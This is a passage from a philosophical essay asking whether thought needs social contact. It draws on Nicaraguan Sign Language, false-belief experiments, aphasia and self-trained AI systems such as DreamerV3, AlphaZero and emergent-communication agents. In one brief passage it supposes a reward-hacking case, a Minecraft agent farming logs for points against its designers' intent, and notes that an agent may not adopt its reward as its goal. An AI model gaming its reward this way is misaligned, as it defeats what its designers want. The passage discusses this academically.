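Even homesigners who get little attention have some contact with other people. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* describes a Nicaraguan boy, "Julio", who lived in a household with other people but had far less conversation than most children. Researchers tested him five times between the ages of seven and twelve. Nobody in his family signed. Only his grandmother engaged with him much, and she didn't gesture often. He didn't go to school between the ages of nine and eleven.

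### How deaf pupils in Managua made a language

Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. According to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, a school opened in Managua in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils and had 251 by 1983. Begby explains that the school tried to teach them lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish, without success. But in the playground the pupils developed a common system of signs, and younger children learned it from them and made it more complex. This system is now a language in its own right, Nicaraguan Sign Language. Researchers call the pupils who developed it the first cohort, and those who learned it from them the second.

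This may be the closest real case to Brandom's puzzle about the first scorekeepers. The pupils arrived without a shared language, and the adults didn't give them one they could use, but the pupils made their own within a few years. They could probably do this because they already knew how to gesture about things and noticed when others misunderstood them. This suggests that thought can come before a shared language, but the pupils had grown up among people, so their case isn't evidence that thought can come before any contact with others.

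### Does language help people understand false beliefs?

The first cohort's version of the language had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, used this to study whether language helps people understand that others can be mistaken. In 2001 they tested eight adults from the first cohort and ten younger signers from the second, using pictures so that participants would need little language to answer. Scientific American describes one story in which a boy leaves the room and another boy moves a toy while he is away. Participants had to finish the story by choosing between a picture of the first boy looking where the toy used to be and one of him looking where it was now.

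The first cohort used few signs for mental states and mostly failed the test. The second cohort used more of these signs and did better, even though they had several years' less experience of other people. Two years later, some members of the first cohort had learned more of these signs and had also improved on the test. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language drives a mature understanding of minds "over and above social experience".

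The improvement in the same adults is better evidence than the difference between cohorts, because their childhoods hadn't changed. But the group was very small, and nobody assigned them at random to learn new signs. Those who learned them may also have had more conversations, which may have helped more than the signs did. The improvement also didn't extend to every test. Five first-cohort signers took a different false-belief test, one that needed almost no language, and did no better when Gagne and Coppola retested them about ten years later.

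Deafness itself doesn't seem to cause the difficulty. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, review a study by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal that gave children three false-belief tests:

| Group | Average age | Average number of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf children of hearing parents who learned to sign late | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
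| Deaf children with another deaf signer at home | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The two groups of deaf children didn't differ reliably in age, non-verbal intelligence or their teachers' ratings of their language. The main known difference was that one group had signed with fluent signers at home. The effect may start early. Meristo and colleagues tracked the gaze of ten deaf and ten hearing children, averaging 23 months old. The hearing children did better when a character had a false belief, but not when the belief was true. Few children that young talk about what people think, so the deaf children's difficulty probably didn't come only from a lack of words for beliefs.

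The age at which people start learning to sign matters too. Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested whether 22 deaf Nicaraguans could tell when a character in a story had a false belief. In one story, a boy fishing thinks he has caught a fish, but the participant can see that it is an old boot. Of the 11 people who had begun learning to sign by the age of ten, 10 passed, compared with only 4 of the 11 who had started later. The number of years they had been signing made no significant difference.

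### Failing the test while understanding people

These results support the developmental claim that conversation helps humans learn to reason about mistaken beliefs. But they don't show that people who fail the tests have no idea that others have minds. Morgan and Kegl also asked their participants to retell a cartoon in which a man finds some banknotes and argues with himself about whether to keep them. Five of the eight people who had failed the false-belief test described at least six of the eight mental states that fluent signers mentioned. They talked about desire, doubt and decisions, but usually left out deception and the fact that the owner didn't know she had dropped her money.

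Gagne and Coppola tried to remove language from the test altogether. Participants saw plates with one, two and four biscuits and chose the plate with four, but those biscuits turned out to be fake. On a second try, everyone chose the plate with two. A newcomer then arrived, and participants could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. Another version used a matchbox containing a key. Participants had to predict whether the newcomer would pair the matchbox with something to light or with a lock.

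| | Predicted that the newcomer would choose the fake biscuits | Predicted that the newcomer would expect matches |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing adults with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners could tell what a person sitting opposite them saw. They also knew that a photograph of a toy duck would still show the duck after someone swapped the duck for a truck. They understood that a picture can be out of date, but they didn't predict that a person's belief would be.

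Four people are too few to establish much. Even if homesigners were as likely as the hearing adults to pass the biscuit test, all four would fail it about one time in sixteen. Begby makes the more serious objection that half of the hearing adults failed a kind of test most five-year-olds pass, although they had spoken Spanish all their lives. He takes this as a sign that the experiment was flawed. He also finds it hard to believe that people who communicate as carefully as homesigners do can't reason about what others know.

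Gagne and Coppola reply that the mistakes weren't random, because everyone who failed predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth. They suggest that the hearing adults mostly dealt with familiar people and so had little practice working out what a stranger might believe. This is plausible, but if it's true, a person can live a normal social life without the ability the test measures, and Begby is right that the test is a poor guide to whether someone understands other people. His objection doesn't explain the other findings, such as the advantage of deaf children who have a signer at home.

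The homesigners are also a problem for Davidson. If failing these tests showed that someone lacks the concept of belief, he would have to say that four adults with ordinary social and working lives had no beliefs. He would do better to deny that the tests measure the concept he had in mind. The homesigners gave up their own false belief as soon as they discovered the fake biscuits. Gagne and Coppola think this shows that they understood they had been wrong. It may show only that they had replaced one belief with another, as with the hare hunter. But Helming's three-year-olds seemed to doubt their own beliefs before they could pass the standard tests, so homesigners who fail the tests might also be able to doubt theirs.

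People reason about many things besides false beliefs. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) report that deaf people who grow up with little or no language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations between things and work out chains of causes. They often learn some of these skills later than other children, as one would expect if language is a major source of information about the world.

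### Children in severe isolation

Social workers in Los Angeles learned of Genie, as researchers called her, in 1970, when she was thirteen. Since she was about twenty months old, her father had kept her shut in a bedroom, often tied to a chair, and had beaten her for making noise. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar.

No one can tell how much of this came from lack of company, because she had also suffered malnutrition and violence, and researchers disagreed about whether she had an intellectual disability from birth. The same doubt arises about Victor, a boy who came out of the woods in southern France in 1800. The physician Philippe Pinel thought he had an impairment from birth. If so, his parents may have abandoned him because of it.

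Cases like Genie's couldn't settle the dispute even if we knew more about them. Opponents of the social view could attribute any poor reasoning to her injuries, while defenders could attribute any good reasoning to her first twenty months, which she spent among people. Her father's punishments were also a kind of social contact, though they taught her to keep quiet rather than which sounds were correct.

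### Reasoning after losing language

Adults who lose language give much clearer evidence about reasoning. Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage, usually after a stroke. Fedorenko and colleagues describe people with severe aphasia who can still do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what somebody else believes. In an example from the New York Times (2024), people with aphasia who are shown 123 followed by 321 can recognise that 456 should be followed by 654.

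Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers first find the areas that respond more when a person understands sentences than during a similar task without language. They then check whether those areas respond during other tasks. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these areas respond little when people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles, read computer code or think about other people's minds, and other brain networks handle those tasks.

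The main challenge to this evidence is that many of the patients may not have lost enough language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that the patients in the best-known cases had lost mainly grammar. They could still match words to pictures and may have kept some inner speech. Patients with deeper losses, who couldn't produce meaningful language and struggled with simple sentences, reasoned worse.

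*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two patients who could still understand events without words. Neither could name a single picture aloud, and one could write the names of only 2 out of 60. But both did well at matching words to pictures, so they hadn't lost language completely.

Fedorenko and colleagues have a good explanation for the patients who reason badly. The language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so a large stroke can damage both. The useful evidence about whether reasoning depends on language therefore comes mainly from patients who have lost only language. It is still unclear whether any of the patients who reason well had lost *all* their language. Even so, if people needed full sentences to reason, those with severe damage to their grammar should have done much worse than they did.

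A defender of the social view can accept all of this. These patients grew up among speakers, so they are like castaways rather than lifelong solitaries. They may have learned to reason by talking and no longer need words to do it. They also still live among people who respond to what they do, so even Kusch's requirement that a thinker currently have company doesn't clearly exclude them.

Pettit has to be more careful, because he says language constitutes human thinking. If he means that people think by silently talking to themselves, aphasia is evidence against him. If he means that they learned from conversation to question themselves and check their answers, that habit might survive the loss of language. The second reading is more plausible, but it makes language the way people acquired the habit rather than what the habit consists of.

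Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that language is essential even for learning to reason. They note that the brain's language areas are already separate from its reasoning areas in children by about age four. But those children have spent four years around other people. The deaf people who learn mathematics without much language are better evidence on this point, though they too had families. Their abilities count against the claim that humans can learn to reason only through a full language, while the false-belief results suggest that conversation helps with at least one kind of reasoning. Neither result shows what someone could think without any contact with other people.

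## An artificial learner trained alone

Unlike an infant, a program doesn't need anyone to feed it. Engineers can start one with random settings, put it in a simulated world and keep all human text and feedback from it. Such a program would come closer to lifelong solitude than any human or ape could. If it met the conditions philosophers set for thought, it would count directly against the constitutive claim.

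### How solitary are the real systems?

DreamerV3 is probably the best candidate. This program learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make tools, mine stone, smelt iron and dig deep underground, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, gave DreamerV3 no recordings of people playing. It played for 100 million steps, in episodes of up to 30 minutes, each in a newly generated world. It found diamonds in all ten training runs, and none of the other algorithms they tried found any. But by the end of training it was getting diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023).

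The training of its successor, Dreamer 4, relied more on other people. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how the system first learned from recordings of hired people playing Minecraft and then practised in its own simulation of the game.

AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It used a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, searched ahead from those suggestions, and trained the network on the results of the search and of the finished games. In results that David Silver and colleagues published in 2018, it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. According to Chai and Railton, its developers argued that it got better as they removed human input.

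Some other systems with "zero" in their names start from a language model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, practised on problems whose answers a program could check. It got rewards for correct answers in the right format and had no worked solutions to imitate. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

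People still chose R1-Zero's problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a single model set its own. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the output from the program and input, an input from the program and output, or the program from examples of inputs and outputs. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For setting a task, it gets 1 minus its own success rate, or nothing if it always or never succeeds. Setting a task it solves in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.75, and setting one it solves in 6 earns 0.25.

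This training raised one model's average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. But the same method added only 3.2 points to a different model of similar size, so the gain depended heavily on what each model had already learned from human text.

Kripke's problem also arose when the model had to find a program from examples, because infinitely many programs fit the examples, just as both plus and quus fit a finite list of sums. So when the model set such a task, Zhao and colleagues had it write a hint in ordinary language, which it had learned from people.

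| System | How it learns | What it gets from people |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Plays Minecraft by itself | The game, the available actions and the rewards |
| AlphaZero | Plays against itself | The rules of the game, including what counts as winning |
| Absolute Zero | Sets and solves its own programming tasks | A model trained on human text, and Python |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Solves problems with checkable answers | A model trained on human text, and the problems and answers |

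The last two are castaways, because their starting models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. AlphaZero is solitary, but it learned a game that people invented, and its program allows only legal moves, so it can play badly but can't break a rule by, for example, moving a rook diagonally. Dreamer is therefore the best case for testing the philosophers' conditions.

### How Dreamer learns

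Dreamer consists of three neural networks that learn at the same time. The world model predicts what will happen, the critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor chooses what to do.

Suppose Dreamer is about to break a block in a dark tunnel. The world model gives an 80% chance that there is more stone behind the block and a 20% chance that there is lava. In a simplified version of one of the formulas that train it, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened:

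- If there is stone, the error is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.
- If there is lava, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61.

After the learner finds lava, the training procedure adjusts the network to give lava a higher probability in similar places. It ignores prediction errors of this kind below 1, so finding stone would change nothing.

In each episode, Dreamer gets 1 point the first time it obtains each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond. It also loses 0.01 points for each heart of health lost and gains 0.01 for each one recovered. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.3%, so a diamond 333 steps away (about 17 seconds) is worth 0.997³³³, or about 0.37 points.

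Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 points from Dreamer's current position. The actor tries digging downwards in the world model's simulation, and the estimated total is 0.9. This is 0.5 more than predicted, so training makes digging downwards more likely. If the total had been 0.1, training would have made it less likely. The actor learns only in simulated stretches of about 15 steps, which is why the program is called Dreamer.

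### Being right and seeming right

Suppose the world model had wrongly learned that gravel contains diamonds. The actor would practise breaking gravel in simulation, and diamonds would appear. Within the simulation, whatever the world model predicts counts as right, just as whatever seems right to the diarist counts as right in the diary of private sensations. But when Dreamer broke gravel in the actual game, it would get no diamond, and the world model's prediction error would be large. Those predictions can be wrong because the game doesn't depend on them.

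The critic is closer to the diarist. It learns partly from its own estimates, and to keep these stable, the training procedure pulls it towards an average of its earlier versions. This resembles checking one copy of the morning paper against another. The training works because the calculation also includes actual rewards from the game.

Dreamer also avoids one difficulty with the hare hunter, whose visits at dusk didn't settle what it expected at noon. Engineers could show Dreamer a scene at noon and read off the world model's prediction. Kripke would object that this is only a fact about what the program *will* predict. But the next image from the game can show that the prediction was wrong, so the prediction doesn't have to supply its own standard of correctness.

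In his 1982 book, Kripke considered the suggestion that an adding machine computes plus because of how it works. He replied that a machine can jam or melt, and that whether this counts as a malfunction depends on what its designer intended. This is a good point about adding machines, and it applies to Dreamer too if a fault in the computer corrupts a stored number. But Dreamer's designers had no view about what was behind the block in the tunnel. They chose how to compare predictions with outcomes, and the game determined the outcome.

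A sceptic can still ask why the comparison counts as a test of a *prediction*. A defender of a teleological account could answer that training preserved the world model's settings because they helped it match what came next. If that answer works for hoverflies, it works here too. Otherwise, Dreamer has errors only in the sense that an engineer can calculate them.

### Trees or pixels?

Davidson would ask whether Dreamer's states are about trees. Dreamer receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels, along with numbers for its health, hunger, breath and the items it is carrying. Much of its training consists of learning to reconstruct these inputs. The claim that its states are about patterns of pixels is therefore more plausible than the claim that Ana's thoughts are about the light reaching her eyes.

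A tree in Minecraft, though only computer data, stays where it is when Dreamer turns away, and it looks different from the other side. In a separate test, Dreamer's world model received five images from a maze and a list of upcoming movements, and predicted the next 45 images. This would be hard without some record of where the walls are. Burge could regard this as a first step towards perceptual constancy, since the walls explain why these images belong together.

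We can also detect when a world model makes mistakes in tracking objects, and we do not need to give it a companion to do so. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that earlier world models of Minecraft changed the item in the player's hand and generated structures that the player had never built.

Dreamer even has something like the two lines that meet at Ana and Ben's table. When it cuts a tree, the image changes and the number of logs it carries goes up. The tree helps to cause both changes. Davidson could reply that an image and a number don't respond to each other as two creatures do, but he used the second creature to find a shared cause, and Dreamer can find one by comparing two of its own inputs. Those inputs also share other causes, such as the program that runs the game, but two creatures' responses also have more than one shared cause.

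Minecraft also has about thirty kinds of creatures, some of which chase the player. Dreamer and a zombie might both respond to a wall and to each other, much as Verheggen's two lions respond to a gazelle. If such interaction is enough to establish that a creature is responding to something in the outside world, then a zombie seems to be a good enough partner. Anyone who thinks the partner must have a mind needs to explain what that mind contributes.

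So Dreamer plausibly has states that represent trees and walls, at least if explanations like Burge's can determine what a state is about.

### Could Dreamer grasp that it was mistaken?

The world model's prediction error changes the networks, but the actor doesn't receive the error as an input. The actor does receive the internal state that produced the prediction and a code for what happened, so it could in principle learn to detect a mismatch. The published results contain no evidence that it does. It might learn to look around more in places where looking around had led to more reward, but that wouldn't show it was checking a belief, as the apes seemed to be when they looked again after two views conflicted.

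Engineers can build learners that respond to their own uncertainty. In 2020, Ramanan Sekar and colleagues described one called Plan2Explore. It trains several predictors and goes to places where their predictions disagree, because it is likely to learn something there. This kind of disagreement within a solitary learner gives it a reason to gather evidence.

Davidson wouldn't accept it as a grasp of error. He would say Plan2Explore only measures how far apart some numbers are, which seems right, since it needn't represent any of its predictors as *false*. But even Dreamer meets Montminy's weaker requirement, that a believer should respond appropriately to new evidence. Its internal state can change during an episode when a tree turns out to be gone, and training between episodes can change what it expects of trees in general.

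A more informative test would be whether a learner that had found a window misleading in one task distrusted it from the first trial of a new task. If an artificial learner passed, a critic couldn't attribute its success to growing up among others, as they could with an ape. Dreamer's results fall far short of this, but the test doesn't require a teacher.

### Commitments and answering for them

Brandom would say that Dreamer can sort blocks but doesn't commit itself to anything by doing so. If its world model predicts stone, that affects what it predicts next and what the actor does. But Dreamer doesn't treat the prediction as a reason it could offer, and nobody attributes the prediction to it as something it has to defend. At most it has the practical intentionality Brandom grants to animals.

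The critic only estimates how much reward the actor is likely to get, so it doesn't hold the actor to account in Brandom's sense. If the actor's behaviour changes, the critic's estimates adjust to the new behaviour. They don't indicate whether the actor has failed to do what it undertook to do, and the actor can't challenge them. Brandom allowed that the participants in a practice could be programs on one machine, but he requires each to recognise the other's authority, and neither the actor nor the critic does.

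Dreamer also can't answer to anyone in Pettit's sense, because it can't say what it intends to do. But no solitary learner could meet that condition, so this failure is weak evidence for or against the constitutive claim.

A more useful question is whether Dreamer could assess its own aims. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes self-reflection as the ability to take an objective view of one's beliefs and values and change them as a result. Ward knew of no test of this ability in AI systems, and Dreamer shows no sign of it. Dreamer can learn that digging for diamonds in a certain cave is too dangerous, because lava ends the episode and its chance of earning more points. But it can't assess whether diamonds are worth having, because its designers set its reward and gave it no means of questioning that reward.

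Chai and Railton point out that people currently set most AI systems' ultimate goals, but that the general idea of agency doesn't include this. An engineer could build a learner with several sources of reward and let it change how much each one counts. To meet the condition, the learner would have to make these changes because of what it had found out about the sources, rather than by chance. Dreamer's failure to do this doesn't show that another solitary learner couldn't.

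### Is a reward already a social norm?

A defender of the social view can object that Dreamer was never really alone. Researchers wanted programs that could find diamonds and had held competitions to build them. They gave Dreamer points for making progress, as a teacher praises a pupil.

Natarajan, in *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, describes three conditions that the philosopher Diane Proudfoot set for a machine to follow a rule:

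- It acts in a social environment that treats some behaviour as correct and some as wrong.
- It attaches normative weight to what it does, so that it gives an answer *as* the correct one.
- It has a history of training, which can consist of examples, rewards and punishments.

Proudfoot's requirement of a history comes from Wittgenstein. *Robots and Rule-following* (2004) credits Wittgenstein in its abstract as the first to argue that a machine without the appropriate history couldn't be intelligent. Natarajan counts even the error formula used to train a language model as a kind of punishment, and by that standard Dreamer's training also included a great deal of punishment.

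But the third condition alone doesn't make training social. If a random number generator had produced the same twelve rewards and nobody had looked at them, Dreamer would have learned the same things. A defender of the social view could say that only the designer's rewards were norms, just as only the right authority can issue a genuine banknote. But a banknote's origin matters because the note is a promise by its issuer, and the designer hasn't promised Dreamer anything. We would need some other reason to think that the origin of Dreamer's rewards affects what its states are about.

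A reward can also differ from what its designer wants. Dreamer gets the point for a log only once per episode. If it got a point for every log, it might spend the whole episode cutting trees. The designers would say it had gone wrong, although it would be doing well by the standard of the rewards. The designers' wish for diamonds is a standard that people hold, and Dreamer has access to it only through the points. Ward adds that a trained agent may not adopt its reward as its own goal, so we may not be able to tell even from the points what the agent is trying to do.

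Okrent's objection to treating punishment as a source of norms also applies here, since rewards that merely make behaviour more frequent don't create a norm that could be broken. When Tom complains to Maya, she can understand what she did wrong, offer an excuse or argue that he is being unfair, but Dreamer can't reply to a point it didn't get. Correction by a person who watched it play would be closer to Tom's complaint, and training on human feedback is closer still.

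Rewards also explain only part of what Dreamer learns. Hafner and colleagues stopped either rewards or the reconstruction of inputs from shaping the world model's representations, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The designers had Dreamer learn to reconstruct images without deciding what those images would show.

A reward chosen in advance is therefore evidence of a human purpose, but it doesn't show that anyone is holding the learner to a norm. Defenders of the social view who say it does would have to count a relation as social even if it lacked both the communication Davidson requires and the mutual recognition Brandom requires. Their position would then be hard to distinguish from the view that a thinker needs some process that selects its behaviour. The hare hunter also meets that requirement, because its hunger is a product of natural selection.

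Natarajan thinks that language models fail the second of Proudfoot's conditions. He imagines one trained in the Middle Ages, which has learned from its texts that the Earth is flat. It can't check this against the world, and editing one of its beliefs would leave related beliefs unchanged. Dreamer has no texts and no community, but it checks its predictions against the world it acts in. If normative weight requires the ability to revise beliefs in light of such evidence, Dreamer comes closer to it than Natarajan's language model does. Proudfoot could reply that Dreamer corrects its predictions without treating any of them *as* correct, and that it lacks the social environment it would need to treat them that way.

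### Can a copy or an inner voice stand in for another person?

AlphaZero trained by playing only against itself, so it always had an opponent. The two sides responded to the same board and to each other's moves, which looks like triangulation.

But the two sides use the same network. They have opposite goals, but if the network rates a position as winning for White, that rating is the same for both sides. Ana and Ben's disagreement about the table gave each of them evidence of a mistake. AlphaZero gets such evidence by searching further ahead or by reaching the end of the game. A chess player who explored both sides' moves on a board at home would get it the same way.

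Two copies of Dreamer could still disagree. If they stood on opposite sides of a wall, one might predict a cave and the other solid rock, because they would have different evidence, like Ana at the door and Ben on the far side of the table. This is true whether or not a new copy would inherit the original's causal history, the question that Swampman left open. But a single learner can get both views by walking round the wall, so the disagreement would have to contribute something besides a second view.

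Language models can produce something more like a conversation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models 8,262 problems and used another language model to look for signs of conversation in the reasoning. After allowing for length, the share of problems where the reasoning contained both questions and answers to them was about 34 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a model with the same origin but without the reasoning training. The share with shifts of perspective was 21 points higher. For QwQ-32B, the corresponding differences were 46 and 38 points.

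When rewriting a sentence, for example, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a phrase and then objected that it added an idea that wasn't in the original. The models did this more on harder problems. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded small language models only for accurate answers in the right format, and the models still began to question themselves and change perspective more often. They improved faster if they had first been trained on examples of conversation rather than monologue.

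Kim and colleagues compare this with an idea they find in Mead and the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin, that thought is an inner conversation. The results fit Pettit's view that questioning oneself is useful even when nobody else is asking, but they don't show that a solitary learner would invent the practice. The models had already learned from human text, which is full of questions, objections and replies, and the rewards made them use this pattern more.

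It is also unclear whether there are several speakers. A question followed by an answer might be one thinker checking its work. Kim and colleagues say that the models *simulate* exchanges between perspectives, and simulating an exchange doesn't require more than one thinker.

Suppose one of the model's voices says that a penny is copper and another asks when the Mint made it. The second voice may bring up something the first overlooked. But if the model has never learned about steel pennies, neither voice can correct the other about them, whereas Joan could.

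Joan also has an authority that the inner voice lacks. If Ruth ignores her, Joan is still there and can stop relying on what Ruth says. If a model drops an objection, nobody is left to insist on it. Only the check on the final answer remains, and that would happen even with a single voice. So an inner voice can do some of what another person does to find mistakes, but it doesn't hold the thinker to anything in Brandom's sense. A separate part of the system might do so if it kept a record of each claim, could refuse to let an objection drop, and had to defend its own verdicts.

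### Do computers refute the private language argument?

Fodor thought computers already showed what was wrong with the private language argument. In *The Language of Thought*, he argued that people think in an inner language they don't learn from anyone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this language to a computer's machine language, the code in which the computer carries out its operations. The computer doesn't learn this code from other computers or use it to talk to them.

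Miller (2021), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Use Private Language?*, presents Fodor's defence as a dilemma about what "private" means:

1. If a language is private only when nobody could know about it except by introspection, then an inner language needn't be private, because others may be able to find out about inner mental life in other ways.
2. If a language is private whenever it is internal and nobody shares it, then a computer's language is private too. Computers plainly use such languages, so private languages are possible.

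Fodor answered the demand for a check by arguing that a system has to use its symbols consistently but doesn't have to establish that it does. A computer uses its symbols consistently because of how it is built.

That reply works well against someone who thinks every use of a symbol needs checking, but less well against Kripke, who asked what makes one use consistent with another. An ordinary computer also has a designer who decided what its codes would stand for, so its machine language may depend on people even if the computer has never communicated with anyone.

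Miller thinks neural networks weaken Fodor's case. In his view, Fodor needs an example with mental states of its own, not just states we ascribe to it. Conventional programs don't provide one, but deep neural networks might. However, we can't understand such a network just by tracking its physical changes. We need a context that we share with it, and according to Miller this shared context introduces the possibility of error. He concludes that the network's language isn't private.

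Dreamer's internal code is a useful test of this argument. The world model turns each image into a set of discrete symbols. No designer decided what the symbols would stand for, and no other system has to use them. But Dreamer also has a decoder that turns the symbols back into images. Researchers can compare these images with what was happening in the game, so other people can learn to read the code even though it is unshared.

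Miller is therefore probably right that such a code isn't private in Wittgenstein's sense, but it doesn't follow that the code depends on other people. Researchers need a shared context to find out what the symbols stand for, but Dreamer was using them to predict the game before anyone tried to read them, and some of those predictions were already wrong. Miller would need a further argument to show that error is possible only once there is an interpreter.

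Fodor's victory would also be limited, because a computer that uses the symbols of his inner language isn't a counterexample to Wittgenstein's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* point out that the words of Wittgenstein's private language refer only to the speaker's immediate sensations. Fodor's symbols can refer to dogs, cities or numbers, so his inner language isn't the kind Wittgenstein's argument was about. Dreamer's code is a stronger challenge to Rhees, who denied that a Crusoe isolated from birth could have anything more than regular habits. Rhees could reply that the code isn't a language, since Dreamer doesn't use it to assert or ask anything, but he would then need another reason to deny that its states could be about the game.

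## Groups of artificial agents that develop norms

Brandom thought that a group of computers might start its own practice, in which their messages had content without any dealings with people. Researchers have since put separate learning agents together to see what develops. Some groups learn to punish, some develop signals and some settle on a shared word. To count as scorekeepers, the agents would also have to track what follows from a signal and whether the sender was entitled to it.

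### Paid to punish

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained populations of 12 neural networks to get more reward in a foraging game. Eight played at a time, for 1,000 steps, in a small world with 24 colours of berry. A berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, and after that every berry was worth 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

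Agents could also fire a beam at one another. In some versions of the game the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one changed colour. The others could see this mark, but the agent itself couldn't. The effects of a hit, in points, were:

| Agent hit | Agent that fired | Agent hit loses or gains | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

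Köster and colleagues compared a game with no taboo, a game with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a game that added a second taboo, which they call a silly rule, on a harmless berry. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry. The silly rule helped, probably because more offences early on gave the agents more practice at punishing. Populations with two taboos spent less time poisoned and, unlike some populations with one, didn't go back to firing at unmarked agents. But they earned more in total only during the middle of training.

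The taboo protected the agents from a danger that none of them had discovered. Köster and colleagues compare this with a custom in some Latin American groups of adding ash to maize as it cooks. The ash helps prevent a vitamin deficiency, although the cooks generally can't explain why they add it. Such protection is an advantage of living in a group, but in the game it comes from replacing a delayed harm with an immediate penalty. If the poisonous berries had tasted bitter, a lone agent could probably have learned to avoid them too.

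It's doubtful that these agents have norms of their own. As Köster and colleagues acknowledge, the game determines who is marked. It also rewards whoever hits a marked agent, and where punishing was never rewarded, the agents soon stopped doing it. To punish, an agent has to recognise the mark but doesn't need to know what the marked agent did. The mark doesn't even show which forbidden berry the offender ate.

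*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms in a way that could make sanctions enough. A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval across a large group encourages it. A pattern is conventional if the group's members repeat it because of precedent. The bounty hunters don't clearly qualify, because they keep punishing for payment. But if agents chose for themselves whom to mark, and newcomers copied the older ones, they might have a norm in this sense.

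That could be enough to explain why mourners wear black. It doesn't explain how thoughts or signals get their content, because a pattern of punishing doesn't determine which punishments were wrong, as Brandom's example of the hut and the leaf showed. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents developed rules about punishing those who fail to punish. Adding more punishment in this way doesn't solve the problem, because we can still ask which of the added punishments were right.

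Sanctions also communicate rules poorly. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that a sanction often doesn't reveal which rule someone has broken, and reports that arbitrary rules are especially hard to learn just by observing sanctions.

### Signals for a private state

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of agents without any human text. (They don't claim that the agents are conscious.) Each agent had a private state, 0, 1 or 2, which it saw only at the start. At each of ten steps it could send one of six tokens or stay silent. It also had to choose one action that depended on its own state and another that depended on its partner's.

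To find the second action, an agent had to add three numbers (its partner's state, its own "context" and the step number) and take the remainder after dividing by 3. For example, if agent A's state is 2, agent B's context is 4 and it is step 1, the sum is 7, so B should choose action 1. B can't see A's state, so A has to signal it.

Nobody assigned meanings to the tokens, but the agents developed a code in all ten runs. Messages raised accuracy on the action that depended on the partner from 33%, which is chance, to 91%. Each pair had its own code. When Wu and Xiao matched senders with receivers from different runs, the messages didn't help on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations they made performance worse.

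A is like the diarist who writes "S" for a private sensation, since only A has access to the state its token stands for. But if A sends the wrong token, B will probably choose the wrong action and both will lose reward, so what seems right to A can be wrong. Wu and Xiao therefore claim that the agents have a language game, Wittgenstein's term for an activity in which words have a rule-governed use. In their view, the reward supplies the practice in which uses can be correct or incorrect. They leave open whether the agents follow a rule or merely act in accordance with one.

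I think the claim is partly right.

The tokens have a public use, and training preserved that use because it worked, the kind of history that Millikan thinks can give a signal content. But the reward doesn't show which agent made a mistake. If A's state is 2 and B acts as though it were 0, they lose the same reward whether A sent the wrong token or B misread the right one. Only the rest of their code shows which happened. The crosses Crusoe put on trees that made him ill also had a use that could go wrong, so it's unclear that the standard for correct use depends on having a partner, though a partner does give an agent a reason to signal.

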